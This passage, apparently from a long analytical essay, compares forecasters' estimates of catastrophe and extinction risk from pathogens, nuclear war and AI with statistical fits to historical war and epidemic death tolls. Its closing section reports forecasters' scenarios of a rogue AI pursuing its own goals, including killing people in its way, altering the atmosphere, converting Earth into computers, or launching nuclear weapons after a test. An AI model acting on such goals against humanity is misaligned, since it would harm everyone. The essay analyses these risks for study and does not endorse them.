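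The superforecasters' median was only about a sixth of that, and the biorisk experts' was well under half. Most forecasters thought that vaccines, antibiotics, disease surveillance and better general health had made large epidemics much less likely. Some pointed to changes that raise the risk, including faster travel, ageing populations, climate change and new patterns of land use. One team noted that many of the worst epidemics happened when an existing disease reached people who had never been exposed to it, as smallpox did in the Americas. Because the world is now so connected, few such populations are left, and a comparable disaster would need a pathogen that is new to everyone.

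These arguments explain why forecasters gave a low probability of catastrophe better than they explain the gap between catastrophe and extinction. By the time a disease has killed 800 million people, most early medical measures have failed, although a late vaccine could still save many of those still alive. The large ratio for natural pathogens must therefore be due more to whatever stops an epidemic from reaching and killing everyone.

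The teams' discussion of engineered pathogens was mostly about who would want to use one. Many forecasters thought biological weapons had little strategic value because an attacker can't aim them, they are difficult and expensive to develop, and there are no past examples of them working well. One forecaster struggled to see why a state would choose them over bullets, poisons or nuclear weapons, which are easier to aim. Others replied that countries without nuclear weapons might want them as a deterrent, that a few groups might want to kill everyone, and that technology might remove some of the drawbacks. Forecasters also disagreed about how hard it would be to create a dangerous enough pathogen, and whether anyone would use it successfully if it existed.

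Past biological attacks have been far smaller than a catastrophe. Millett and Snyder-Beattie found 18 cases between 1915 and 2000 in which states used or possibly used biological weapons. In their data on Japanese attacks on Chinese towns, the average attack caused 330 casualties, and the one that led to a regional outbreak killed an estimated 30,000 people. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would kill about 27,000 times as many people as that outbreak.

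The gap between catastrophe and extinction forecasts should be wider for engineered pathogens because killing everyone has doubtful strategic value. A government that wants to win a war needs its own people to survive, and a laboratory that has an accident isn't trying to kill anyone. Either might cause a catastrophe by mistake, but neither would then set out to kill the last survivors, and few people would want to.

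### Agreement about the routes, disagreement about the total

Biorisk experts estimated a chance of extinction from engineered pathogens a hundred times higher than superforecasters did, but the two groups' forecasts for particular routes by 2050 look similar.

| Forecast for the period to 2050 | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory escapes killing more than 1,000 people | 0.68 | 0.5 |
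| Biological attacks killing more than 1,000 people | 2 | 3.4 |
| Biological attacks killing more than 100,000 people | 0.19 | 0 |
| Countries thought to have biological weapons programmes | 7 | 10.5 |

The first three rows give the expected number of events, and the rows for attacks add the medians for states and for other groups. Experts expected more small attacks than superforecasters did but fewer large ones. Their median forecast was zero attacks killing more than 100,000 people, whether by states or by other groups. It is strange for the same profession to give a 1 percent chance that an engineered pathogen will leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100.

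Besides the possibility that the experts had in mind a route the questions missed, Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates to their estimates for each route. There are also simpler explanations. The extinction forecast runs fifty years longer, and an expert might expect nearly all the danger to come after 2050. Most of the questions about routes were optional, so the experts who answered them may not be the seven who completed the final survey. And a question about escapes killing more than 1,000 people does not distinguish an escape that kills 2,000 from one that kills a billion, so two experts could agree on how often accidents will happen and still disagree enormously about how bad the worst one will be.

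The last explanation can't account for the zero on large attacks, though, and some of the experts probably had inconsistent views. This makes their 1 percent extinction forecast less trustworthy. The superforecasters' figures fit together better, but they gave no written reasons, so readers can't check why they thought an engineered catastrophe would so rarely end in extinction.

### Natural against engineered pathogens

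The superforecasters put the risk of catastrophe at about 560 times the risk of extinction for natural pathogens, and about 80 times for engineered ones. This implies that a catastrophe would have a 0.18 percent chance of ending in extinction if the pathogen were natural and a 1.3 percent chance, seven times higher, if it were engineered.

A good reason for this difference is that we have much more historical evidence about natural disease. Humans and similar species have survived for so long that, according to Ord, the risk of extinction from all natural causes must be below 0.1 percent a century. ÓhÉigeartaigh considers a natural pandemic very unlikely to be the main cause of extinction and knows of no credible work that describes how it could happen. We can learn little about a designed pathogen from the fossil record or past plagues, since nobody has yet caused a pandemic by deliberately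 releasing one.

Deliberately designing a pathogen could weaken some of the limits on a pandemic. Natural selection would not have shaped the pathogen's initial traits, so the trade-off between spreading and killing would give less protection. Someone might also design it to resist existing medicines. Millett and Snyder-Beattie argue that no single natural disease is the worst in every respect, but that each of the worst features exists in some disease, and that biotechnology might one day combine them. However, finding these features in separate diseases doesn't show that one organism could have them all, and natural selection would start to change the pathogen as soon as it began to spread.

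Deliberate release could weaken other limits. A natural epidemic usually starts in one place, which gives everyone else some warning, while an attacker could start one in several places or try again after the first had ended. Suppose a second disease, as bad as the invented one at the start of this section, struck the 160 million survivors. If it were unrelated to the first, about 3 million people would be left, more than 600 times the threshold for extinction. The real number would probably be higher, because many survivors of the first disease would live in isolated places, and those in the cities would be thinly spread and wary of strangers. An attacker would also need to survive the first disease and keep working in a ruined society.

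The remaining limits depend much less on where the pathogen came from. People's immune systems would still differ, epidemics would still run short of people to infect, and distance would still protect some communities. A pathogen also can't look for the people it has missed. One proposed exception is mirror bacteria, synthetic organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in existing life. Leading biologists warned in 2024 that these might get past the immune systems of people, animals and plants. *Moderately skeptical of risks of mirror biology* argues, however, that new risks like this one mostly turn out smaller than they first seem.

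If accidents and ordinary warfare can't cause human extinction, the ratio for engineered pathogens depends on what share of catastrophes are attempts to kill everyone and how often those attempts succeed. The superforecasters' 1.3 percent would follow if one engineered catastrophe in twenty were such an attempt and about a quarter of those succeeded. The biorisk experts' 33 percent would require about two-thirds of the catastrophes to be such attempts and half of those to succeed. A two-thirds share seems too high, given how few groups have ever wanted to kill everyone.

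Even the standard example of such a group is disputed. Ord's book and Millett and Snyder-Beattie's paper both say that Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that attacked people with nerve gas and tried to make biological weapons, wanted to destroy humanity. Thorstad says this is false, and ÓhÉigeartaigh writes that the cult wanted to kill everyone except its own several thousand members. The tournament might have counted that as extinction, since its threshold was 5,000 people, but a plan that needs several thousand chosen people to survive is harder to carry out than one that doesn't.

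### How strong is the case for a high risk?

Ord's estimate of one in 30 for engineered pandemics is the best-known high estimate. His argument, as Thorstad quotes it, starts from the speed of progress in biology, where the cost of reading a genome has fallen by a factor of 10,000 since 2007. As techniques get cheaper, more people can use them, which raises the chance that one of them wants to cause mass death. Ord adds that even the most secure laboratories have let pathogens escape, and that the Soviet Union employed 9,000 scientists in a secret weapons programme. He finds no evidence that any state has tried to make a pathogen that would threaten all of humanity, but thinks deterrence could give one a reason to try.

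Thorstad accepts most of these facts but denies that they support a risk of one in 30. A weapons expert he quotes concluded that the Soviet programme, after twenty years, had not produced anything that would change the outcome of a battle. States that want a deterrent already have nuclear weapons, which they can aim at chosen targets. A US government report of about a thousand pages on the most controversial laboratory research contains no modelled death toll above 80 million. He concludes that Ord shows that some people might want to cause a global disaster and that biology is advancing, but not that the advances will give those people the means to do it.

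He makes a similar complaint about Ord's one in 10,000 for natural pandemics, saying that nobody would expect even one existential catastrophe if Covid-19 happened 10,000 times. A commenter on the post replied that the right comparison is with 10,000 different natural pandemics, some of which would be much deadlier than Covid-19. This is a fair correction, but Ord thinks most of the natural risk comes from a pandemic that causes a permanent collapse of civilisation, and little of it from disease killing everyone. We can therefore learn almost nothing from his one in 10,000 about the ratio of catastrophe to extinction.

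The same commenter had a better objection to the argument about engineered pathogens. Ord's estimate covers the whole century, and evidence about amateur biology in 2023 or Soviet laboratories in the 1980s can't show what will be possible in 2085. Another commenter agreed that a figure as high as Ord's would need further arguments, and noted that vaccines and protective equipment will improve too.

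Thorstad also relies on what he calls a sceptical consensus among experts, but that consensus is weaker than he suggests. According to one study he quotes, the most likely bioterrorist attack would use a poor strain and crude methods, and would kill far fewer people than popular scenarios assume. This describes the typical attack, while an extinction forecast concerns the rarest. The tournament's biorisk experts were not sceptics, although there were few of them and they were probably more worried than most of their colleagues.

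Ord's estimate is also hard to defend publicly because anyone with a convincing account of how a pathogen could kill everyone has good reason not to publish it. Thorstad complains that he has struggled to get people to tell him directly what the threat is supposed to be. The secrecy is reasonable, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether the unpublished arguments are strong or weak. Because strong ones may exist, it seems right to raise the superforecasters' estimate somewhat, though hardly by the factor of more than 300 that separates it from Ord's.

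Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate the risk of extinction by three methods and show their calculations. Two of the three give low figures. The first method uses the 2 percent chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic in the 2008 Oxford survey, which they call subjective and unreliable. The second starts with an estimate that accidents in American research on potential pandemic pathogens have a 0.002 to 0.1 percent chance each year of starting a global pandemic. They double this to allow for deliberate misuse, then multiply it by four because they assume that a quarter of the research is done in the United States, which gives 0.016 to 0.8 percent. They also assume that one in 10,000 of these pandemics would end in extinction or permanent collapse, so the chance over a century is between 0.00016 and 0.008 percent. The third method extrapolates from the death tolls of past attacks and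 wars and gives figures of about the same size.

The top of the second range is close to the superforecasters' 0.01 percent and about 1/400 of Ord's estimate. Thorstad thinks even these numbers have little support, and the paper describes the one in 10,000 as "somewhat arbitrary". That figure applies to any global pandemic that starts in a laboratory, including ones that kill a few million people. If, for example, one such pandemic in 100 killed a tenth of humanity, the chance that a catastrophe ends in extinction would be about 1 percent, close to the superforecasters' 1.3 percent.

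*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) makes a similar calculation from the tournament's forecasts. It assumes that nobody can yet engineer a pathogen capable of causing extinction, but that someone will be able to later. From then on, an engineered pandemic has a 0.2 percent chance of ending in extinction by the superforecasters' numbers and a 3.9 percent chance by the experts'. These are lower than the 1.3 and 33 percent above, presumably because they cover any large engineered pandemic, not only one that kills a tenth of humanity.

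Millett and Snyder-Beattie expect their low figures to be underestimates, because the figures come from historical data and leave out the technology that worries people most. They also argue that doubts about a very small estimate should usually raise it. This is reasonable, and it suggests that the superforecasters' ratio of 80 for engineered pathogens may be too large. But getting close to the experts' ratio of 3 would require assuming that attempts to kill everyone will be common and will often work.

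### Islands as refuges

Disease needs contact to spread, so several researchers have looked for places that could cut themselves off. Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics*, compared 20 island states with more than 250,000 people each. According to Global Voices' *Is the Caribbean apocalypse-proof?* (2020), Wilson suggested that a closed, self-sufficient island could shelter a technologically skilled population able to repopulate the Earth. He thought people on smaller islands might well survive too.

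A later study by researchers in New Zealand, summarised by Newswise, scored 20 island nations on 14 factors, including education, health security, military strength and vulnerability to climate change. Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, Japan and Cuba scored highest. The study also looked at the early months of Covid-19, when remoteness and having few visitors seem to have helped. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), a review of which places could best withstand global catastrophes, reports that the more democratic island nations kept Covid-19 out more effectively and had fewer deaths from it. On the mainland, China and Western Australia also kept the virus from spreading widely for about two years.

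Covid-19 was mild compared with the diseases in question, and governments would have more reason to close their borders to something worse. *Protecting an island nation from extreme pandemic threats* modelled the decision and found that closure could be worth its cost in a very severe pandemic, provided it had some chance of working. The longer the closure and the greater the loss of trade, the more expected deaths it would take to justify closing. But ministers would have to decide quickly, probably before anyone knew how deadly the disease was. Boyd and Wilson list the speed of closure among the factors that researchers have hardly studied.

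An island that closes too late may do worse than the mainland. *Modeling the Impact of Pandemic Influenza on Pacific Islands* (Wilson, Mansoor and colleagues, 2005) reports that the 1918 influenza killed about 10 percent of the people of Tahiti and 19 to 22 percent of those in Western Samoa. Worldwide, it killed between 1 and 5 percent. Isolation may have raised the death toll on these islands, since people exposed to few diseases may have less immunity to a new one.

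Very small islands also depend on outside help. The Pitcairn Islands in the Pacific, which have one of the world's smallest populations, had no hospitalisations or deaths from Covid-19. But *COVID-19 preparedness and response in the Pitcairn Islands* credits years of investment in the health centre and support from Britain and from specialists abroad. For two years the islanders also went without medical tests and operations that they could only get elsewhere. After a global catastrophe there would be no outside help, and Pitcairn has far too few people to rebuild a population alone. Jehn and colleagues find that isolation helps protect larger places from disease too, but even Australia, which they consider resilient to the widest range of disasters, needs trade.

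Humanity would avoid extinction if even one town in one of these refuges survived. If each of Boyd and Wilson's 20 states had only a 20 percent chance of keeping a disease out, independently of the others, the chance of all 20 failing would be 0.8 to the power of 20, or about 1.2 percent. Even then, some people on the infected islands would survive. Independence is again the weak assumption, since every government might make the same mistake about when to close its borders, and an attacker could release the pathogen on an island before its borders shut.

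## What past death tolls imply for the ratio

Estimates of who would survive in a refuge depend on guesses about particular places and governments. Statisticians have tried another approach, measuring how quickly disasters become rarer as they become deadlier, regardless of how people die. If that pattern continued beyond the deadliest events on record, it would give a ratio of catastrophe risk to extinction risk without relying on forecasters. For wars and epidemics, the ratio is between about 3 and 5, far below the superforecasters' 54 for nuclear weapons and 80 for engineered pathogens.

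### Power laws and the tail exponent

War deaths vary enormously. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) puts the median interstate war since 1823 at 7,900 battle deaths and the Second World War at 16.6 million, about 2,100 times as many. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English scientist better known for his work on weather forecasting, argued in the mid-20th century that the sizes of wars follow a power law. Whenever the death toll rises by a given factor, the number of wars that reach it falls by a fixed factor. As a formula,

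P(toll above *x*) = *C* × *x*^(−*a*),

where *C* is a constant and *a* is the tail exponent. If *a* is 0.5, disasters that kill ten times as many people are about 3.2 times rarer, whether the step is from 10,000 deaths to 100,000 or from 10 million to 100 million.

A catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity and extinction kills practically everyone, so the toll rises by a factor of ten between them. The constant cancels, which leaves

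catastrophe-to-extinction ratio = 10^*a*.

The tail exponent that matches a forecast is therefore the base-10 logarithm of its ratio.

| Forecast for 2100 | Ratio | Tail exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pathogens, superforecasters | 560 | 2.7 |
| Engineered pathogens, superforecasters | 80 | 1.9 |
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 54 | 1.7 |
| Nuclear weapons, nuclear experts | 15 | 1.2 |
| AI, superforecasters | 5.6 | 0.75 |
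| AI, AI experts | 4 | 0.6 |
| Engineered pathogens, biorisk experts | 3 | 0.5 |

### Exponents from wars and epidemics

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) tests Richardson's claim on 95 wars between 1823 and 2003. A power law fits the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths well. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) goes back 2,000 years and includes civil wars and mass killings by dictatorships. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) applies the same approach to 72 epidemics since 429 BC. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) covers epidemics between 1600 and 1945. It measures deaths per year as a share of world population, so its ratio is for a tenfold rise in the annual death rate, not in the total toll.

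These researchers report the exponent differently. Clauset's 1.53 describes the chance of a toll of exactly *x*, and is one more than *a*. Cirillo and Taleb report 1/*a*. Anyone who mistook 1.53 for *a* would get a ratio of 34 and might conclude that past wars nearly support the superforecasters.

| Source | Data | Published figure | *a* | Ratio | Chance that a catastrophe ends in extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
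| Clauset | Interstate wars | 1.53 | 0.53 | 3.4 | 30% |
| Cirillo and Taleb | Conflicts, actual tolls | 1.50 | 0.67 | 4.6 | 22% |
| Cirillo and Taleb | Conflicts, scaled to today's population | 1.59 | 0.63 | 4.3 | 23% |
| Cirillo and Taleb | Epidemics | 1.62 | 0.62 | 4.1 | 24% |
| Marani and colleagues | Epidemics, deaths per year | 0.71 | 0.71 | 5.1 | 19% |

Other studies of whole wars agree. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) gives an exponent of 1.5 to 1.7 in Clauset's form, which implies ratios of about 3 to 5. For single attacks within a war, the exponent is about 2.5 and the ratio is 32. Whole wars are the better comparison because the tournament counted all deaths over five years, though a nuclear exchange that ended within a day might resemble a single attack in some ways.

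The low ratio for wars doesn't depend on a few doubtful death tolls. Cirillo and Taleb made 100,000 copies of their data, each time leaving out up to a tenth of the larger conflicts at random. In more than 99 percent of the copies, *a* stayed below 1, which keeps the ratio below 10. The epidemic result is less certain because only about 25 epidemics were large enough to use. The published estimate of 1/*a* is 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52, and an estimate two standard errors lower would give a ratio of about 53.

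### Forecasters and the record disagree about the last step

Using data on past wars, Clauset's 2018 paper, *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, put the chance of a war with a billion battle deaths at 50 percent over the next 1,339 years, according to a discussion of Vasco Grilo's post *Can a war cause human extinction?*. At a constant rate, the chance between the tournament and 2100 is about 4 percent, which matches the superforecasters' figure for a nuclear catastrophe. But with Clauset's exponent for the distribution of war deaths, the chance of eight billion deaths over the same period is about 1.3 percent, or 18 times their figure for nuclear extinction.

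The match at 4 percent is partly luck, because the tournament's question covered only nuclear weapons and Clauset counts only soldiers killed in battle. If a future war killed civilians in the same proportion as the Second World War, which killed about 73 million people in all, the chance of a catastrophe would be between 9 and 10 percent. That is the same order of magnitude as the forecasts, and the ratio would still be 3.4.

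Marani and colleagues estimate that, at the recent rate of new outbreaks, an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza occurs about once in 400 years. Extending their curve gives an epidemic that kills at a rate of a tenth of humanity a year about every 3,100 years, and one fast enough to kill everyone in a year about every 16,000 years. In a 2021 conference abstract, Marani and colleagues estimated an expected wait of under 12,000 years for a pandemic that kills most people. The extended curve implies a chance by 2100 of about 2.5 percent that an epidemic kills a tenth of humanity in a year, and about 0.5 percent that one kills everyone. For natural pathogens, the superforecasters gave 1 percent and 0.0018 percent, which are lower by a factor of 2.5 for catastrophe and about 270 for extinction.

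The study left out epidemics that vaccines or treatments ended, which may explain why its figure for catastrophe is higher but can't explain a 270-fold difference. The superforecasters may have underestimated how often a very bad disaster becomes a worse one. Or they may have assumed a physical limit on death tolls somewhere between a tenth of humanity and all of it, which the power law doesn't include.

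### A ceiling at the world's population

The power law must have some upper limit. As Grilo points out, it makes the step from 800 million deaths to 8 billion exactly as likely as the step from 8 billion to 80 billion, which is impossible because only about 8 billion people are alive. The formula also goes wrong before it reaches 8 billion. With an exponent of 0.63, it gives a war that had killed 95 percent of humanity a 97 percent chance of killing everyone else, because the toll would only have to rise by another 5 percent. That is probably far too high, because the 400 million people still alive would include most of those who are hardest to reach.

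Cirillo and Taleb add a ceiling for a different reason. When *a* is below 1, the average toll under a power law is infinite, and no war can kill more people than there are. Their solution is to convert each real toll *Y* into a "dual" toll *Z*, which has no upper limit. If *H* is the world's population, and leaving out a small correction for the minimum size of a war,

*Z* = −*H* × ln(1 − *Y*/*H*).

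*Z* and *Y* are almost equal for small tolls, but *Z* grows without limit as *Y* approaches *H*. The power law is then fitted to *Z*.

Cirillo and Taleb used this method to estimate the average toll of a large conflict, and got about twice the average in their data. The method also gives a ratio of catastrophe to extinction. With 8 billion people, 800 million deaths correspond to a dual toll of 843 million, and a disaster that leaves 5,000 survivors corresponds to one of about 114 billion. The second dual toll is 136 times the first, though the death toll is only 10 times as high, so the ratio is 136^0.63, or about 22. Their epidemic exponent gives about 21.

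The ceiling therefore accounts for much of the difference between the historical ratio of about 4 and the superforecasters' 54, and raises the ratio above the nuclear experts' 15. Even this version of the curve probably overstates the chance of extinction, because it gives a war that has killed 95 percent of people a 37 percent chance of leaving fewer than 5,000 alive.

Other formulas would also keep the toll below the world's population. Suppose, as an invented alternative, that

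*Z* = *Y* / (1 − *Y*/*H*).

For the Second World War, this differs from Cirillo and Taleb's dual toll by less than 2 percent. Close to extinction, however, each tenfold cut in the number of survivors now makes the event about a quarter as likely. A tenfold rise in the toll has the same effect for smaller disasters. The ratio becomes about 31,000.

Past tolls can hardly distinguish between the two formulas, because the formulas give clearly different results only at tolls no war has reached. The superforecasters' ratio of 54 falls between 22 and 31,000, so it doesn't show that they underrated the tail. Someone might reasonably arrive at that ratio if they accepted the power law for recorded wars and thought the last survivors would be somewhat harder to reach than Cirillo and Taleb's curve implies. The ratio then depends on views about refuges, food and contagion, which the death tolls were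 supposed to make unnecessary.

### How similar data give very different risks

The result of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's third method, which they call a "naive power law extrapolation", depends heavily on how often they assume a mass-casualty attack would lead to extinction. They take an exponent of 0.5 from earlier work on terrorism with chemical and biological weapons. The chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people is (5 billion)^(−0.5), or about 0.0014 percent. They assume one attack a year, and that a tenth of attacks this deadly would lead to extinction, which gives a yearly extinction risk of 1.4 in a million.

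The same formula gives each attack a 0.0035 percent chance of killing more than 800 million people, so their ratio is 25. The power law contributes only a factor of 2.5. The other factor of ten comes from their assumption that one such attack in ten ends in extinction, which they justify in a few words about the breakdown of society.

The war estimate uses an exponent of 0.41, which implies that one war in 10,000 kills more than 5 billion people. It assumes that a new war starts every two years, that biological weapons are responsible for a tenth of the wars that deadly, and that a tenth of those end in extinction. The yearly extinction risk is then 5 in 10 million, and the ratio is about 21.

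This estimate is probably too low, even if war deaths do follow a power law. The calculation starts the power law at one death, which implies that only about one war in 900 would be as deadly as the Second World War, although the data cover just 97 wars. The standard list of interstate wars includes only those with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Starting the power law there would raise the war estimate by a factor of 17, but it would raise the chance of catastrophe by the same factor, so the ratio would stay at 21.

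Grilo's *Can a war cause human extinction?* reached a far lower figure for war. It responded to Stephen Clare, who had used a power law fitted by the political scientist Bear Braumoeller. In that fit, any given war has a 3 in 10,000 chance of causing at least 8 billion battle deaths. Clare's estimate was 0.0124 percent a year, or just under 1 percent by 2100.

Grilo took the combatants killed each year between 1816 and 2014 as a share of the world's population, and fitted 111 kinds of probability distribution to the deadliest years. His power law put the chance of extinction at 0.0122 percent a year, almost the same as Clare's. A generalised Pareto distribution, from a family that includes both power-law tails and curves with a fixed maximum, put it at exactly zero. The two curves fitted the data about equally well, explaining 99.7 and 99.8 percent of the variation. The median estimate across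 all 111 distributions was 6.36 × 10^−14 a year, or about one extinction in 16 trillion years. That is some two billion times lower than the power law's estimate.

Clare agreed that his own estimate was too high, but thought a risk of one in 16 trillion was implausible in a world with 12,000 nuclear warheads, research into biological weapons and several conflicts that might draw in great powers. Grilo replied that the figure was a starting point based on historical deaths, not his overall best guess.

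Clare also objected to treating each year as a separate draw, since large wars last several years and their death tolls are linked. Grilo answered that a war could kill 8 billion people over a century without causing extinction, because children would be born in the meantime. The world's population grew by 2.2 percent during the First World War and 4.85 percent during the Second. This is a fair defence of using yearly deaths, but his test for extinction is too strict, because it requires a war to kill 100 percent of people in a single year. A war that killed 99.9 percent of people in each of three successive years would leave eight of 8 billion people alive without meeting that test.

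Grilo's follow-up, *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (2024), has the same problem. It fits power laws to smaller and smaller groups of the deadliest years for conflicts between 1400 and 2000. In the discussion *Vasco, how do your estimates account for model uncertainty?*, he reports that using only the 33 worst years gives a yearly extinction risk of 1.72 × 10^−10. This is some evidence that the curve steepens at the top, as it would if a ceiling were starting to take effect. But the deaths in those years probably come from far fewer than 33 wars, so the fit rests on little independent data. Cirillo and Taleb also fitted a generalised Pareto distribution, to 331 whole conflicts, and found a very heavy tail.

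For epidemics too, a power law is not the only distribution that fits. Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed Cirillo and Taleb's data and found that other distributions explain them as well as a power law does. An earlier comment, *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020), proposes a truncated log-normal distribution. In a log-normal distribution the logarithms of the tolls follow a bell curve, so the tail exponent rises with the toll. The ratio between the probability of losing at least a tenth of humanity and that of losing everyone is therefore larger than the ratio for smaller tolls that also differ tenfold.

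Many curves fit the data, so the answer depends on how to combine them. Clare favours averaging their estimates, which gives the power law substantial influence even if most other curves imply almost no risk. Grilo prefers the median, because one extreme model can dominate an average. In his example, 33 models give practically no risk and a 34th gives 0.0219 percent a year, so the average is about 0.00065 percent a year. That adds up to 0.05 percent by 2100, close to the superforecasters' 0.074 percent for nuclear weapons.

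Clare's argument is stronger. A median ignores the model that accounts for most of the risk, however plausible that model is, if fewer than half the models agree with it. The estimate should depend on how likely the power law is to hold for the largest death tolls. Someone who gives Clauset's curve a 6 percent chance of holding all the way to extinction, and otherwise expects survivors, should put the chance that a catastrophe ends in extinction at about 1.8 percent, close to the 1.9 percent implied by the superforecasters' nuclear forecasts.

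### How far the record reaches

Nobody can test that 6 percent against history, because the deadliest recorded events fall well short of the range in question. The armed conflict that Cirillo and Taleb found killed the largest share of the world's population, the wars of China's Three Kingdoms, killed 19 percent. It lasted at least sixty years, so it would not count as a catastrophe in the tournament's sense. The Second World War killed about 3 percent. None of the 51 wars used to estimate Clauset's exponent killed even a twentieth of humanity. To apply to the forecasts, the exponent would have to hold for wars that kill anywhere from a tenth of humanity to all of it.

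Epidemics come closer. By Cirillo and Taleb's middle estimates, the plague of Justinian killed about 29 percent of the world's population in 541 and 542, and the Black Death killed about 35 percent. Both tolls are very uncertain, and Cirillo and Taleb date the Black Death to a 22-year period, so it might not meet the five-year limit.

If both count, humanity has had two catastrophes from disease and survived both. With Cirillo and Taleb's exponent and no ceiling, each would have had a 24 percent chance of ending in extinction, so the chance of surviving both would have been 58 percent. With the superforecasters' ratio for natural pathogens, that chance would have been more than 99 percent. Surviving both therefore favours the superforecasters' ratio by odds of only about 1.7 to 1. Humanity would have to survive about eleven such epidemics for the odds to reach 20 to 1.

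## Why forecasters give AI a smaller gap

Wars and epidemics have a record of death tolls, even if it is open to dispute. No AI system has caused a disaster on a scale close to the Black Death's, so forecasts of AI catastrophe depend almost entirely on arguments about what future systems might do. The tournament's superforecasters considered AI less likely than nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe but more likely to cause extinction, because they expected about 18 percent of AI catastrophes to end in extinction, compared with 1.9 percent of nuclear ones.

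Those forecasts date from October 2022, and AI has since advanced faster than the superforecasters expected. The institute asked a smaller group about AI again in spring 2023, and their answers make the small gap seem much less certain.

### Three ways AI could kill a tenth of humanity

The tournament's question about AI covered very different events. Someone could use AI to design a pathogen and release it. AI could start a war or make one worse. An AI system pursuing its own goals, often called a rogue AI, could kill people because they were in its way or as a side effect.

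A pathogen designed with AI would still need people to spread it, and a nuclear war that began with an AI's mistake would burn the same cities as any other. The superforecasters thought that 1.3 percent of catastrophes from engineered pathogens and 1.9 percent of nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction, so 1.5 percent is a reasonable guess for misuse and war. For rogue AI the guess has to be much higher, perhaps 50 percent. If rogue AI accounts for a share *w* of AI catastrophes, and a share *r* of those end in extinction, then

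P(extinction | AI catastrophe) = *w* × *r* + (1 − *w*) × 1.5%.

If *r* is 50 percent, *w* must be about a third to produce the superforecasters' overall figure of 18 percent. Of their 2.13 percent chance of an AI catastrophe, roughly 0.7 percentage points would then come from rogue AI and 1.4 from misuse and war. Rogue AI would account for about 94 percent of the extinction risk.

Nobody knows that *r* is 50 percent, so the table shows the share of rogue AI that other values would require.

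| Chance that a rogue AI catastrophe ends in extinction | Share needed for the superforecasters' 18% | Share needed for the AI experts' 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 70% | 100% |
| 50% | 34% | 48% |
| 75% | 22% | 32% |
| 100% | 17% | 24% |

If fewer than about 18 percent of rogue-AI catastrophes ended in extinction, the superforecasters' figure would be impossible to reach, whatever share of AI catastrophes involved a rogue system. Even if all of them ended in extinction, the superforecasters would have to think that a sixth of AI catastrophes involved a rogue system. The implied chance of such a system killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 is still only 0.4 to 1.5 percent, depending on the row.

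The same model fits how the forecasts change over time. The superforecasters expected only 1 percent of AI catastrophes up to 2030 to end in extinction, so under the model none of those catastrophes would come from rogue AI. With *r* at 50 percent, their forecasts imply a rogue share of about 5 percent for 2031 to 2050 and nearly half for 2051 to 2100. The AI experts' forecasts imply a share of about 45 percent for 2031 to 2050. Both groups could therefore have expected much the same sequence, with misuse first and rogue systems later, but disagreed about the dates.

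The 1.5 percent could easily be too low, because AI might help an attacker find a pathogen that gets around the limits on ordinary epidemics. If a tenth of misuse and war catastrophes ended in extinction, rogue AI would only need to cause about 20 percent of AI catastrophes to give the overall 18 percent. The forecasters may also have counted AI-designed pathogens under pathogens and AI-triggered wars under nuclear weapons, which would leave little except rogue AI in the AI category. If rogue AI caused nine-tenths of the catastrophes in that category, and each had a 20 percent chance of ending in extinction, that would also give 18 percent. So forecasters can give AI a small gap without thinking that a rogue AI would usually kill everyone.

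### What the teams wrote about AI

The teams' main argument against extinction from AI was one they also made about nuclear war. One team wrote that "it would be extremely difficult to kill everyone". Another thought that finding and killing enough people to leave fewer than 5,000 would take so many resources that an AI would need to have extinction as its explicit goal.

Several teams doubted that an AI would have a reason to kill people in remote places. One pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and that uncontacted tribes number about ten thousand. Another compared people in remote parts of Papua New Guinea to raccoons, which an AI would have no reason to exterminate because they pose little or no threat to it. A third thought that even a "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips, would probably not search every jungle village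 for material.

Teams also expected people to resist. An AI planning to kill everyone would first have to gain control of mines, chip supplies and robots, and the armed forces of the United States, Russia, China and other countries could attack it in the meantime. One team added that AI might help defenders as well as attackers, for example by speeding up vaccine design.

The teams listed many ways an AI could kill people. Hadshar's summary includes pathogens, nuclear weapons, attacks on supply chains, tiny self-copying robots and technologies that nobody has thought of yet. One team imagined a military computer virus that passes a test by launching nuclear weapons at a simulated enemy, then decides to prove itself in a real attack. Some forecasters thought a single careless developer would be enough to cause a disaster.

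A long list of methods is a good reason to raise the probability of catastrophe, but much of this list doesn't explain a small gap. It includes pathogens and nuclear weapons, for which the superforecasters' own gaps are 80 and 54. Someone who thinks a rogue AI would mostly use these weapons needs another reason to expect so few survivors.

In some of the teams' other scenarios, an AI could kill even the villagers without anyone searching the jungle for them. It might lower the amount of oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, cool the planet because computers run better at low temperatures, or turn the Earth's matter into computing equipment. These scenarios directly answer the comparison with raccoons. But changing the whole atmosphere would take far more industrial power than exists today, so they are much more speculative than a pandemic and would probably take much longer.

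The rest of the debate was about whether dangerous systems would exist. Skeptical forecasters argued that current methods would need new breakthroughs, that past predictions of human-level AI had failed, and that governments would regulate AI or keep it away from critical systems. Others replied that recent progress had been faster than expected, that safety research was falling behind, and that people would hand over control to AI because it was efficient. These arguments concern how likely a disaster is, but they also affect the gap, because misuse needs a less capable AI than a takeover does. A person who expects AI to stall should therefore expect most AI catastrophes to come from misuse, and should give a larger gap than someone who expects rapid progress.

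### If general AI arrives by 2070

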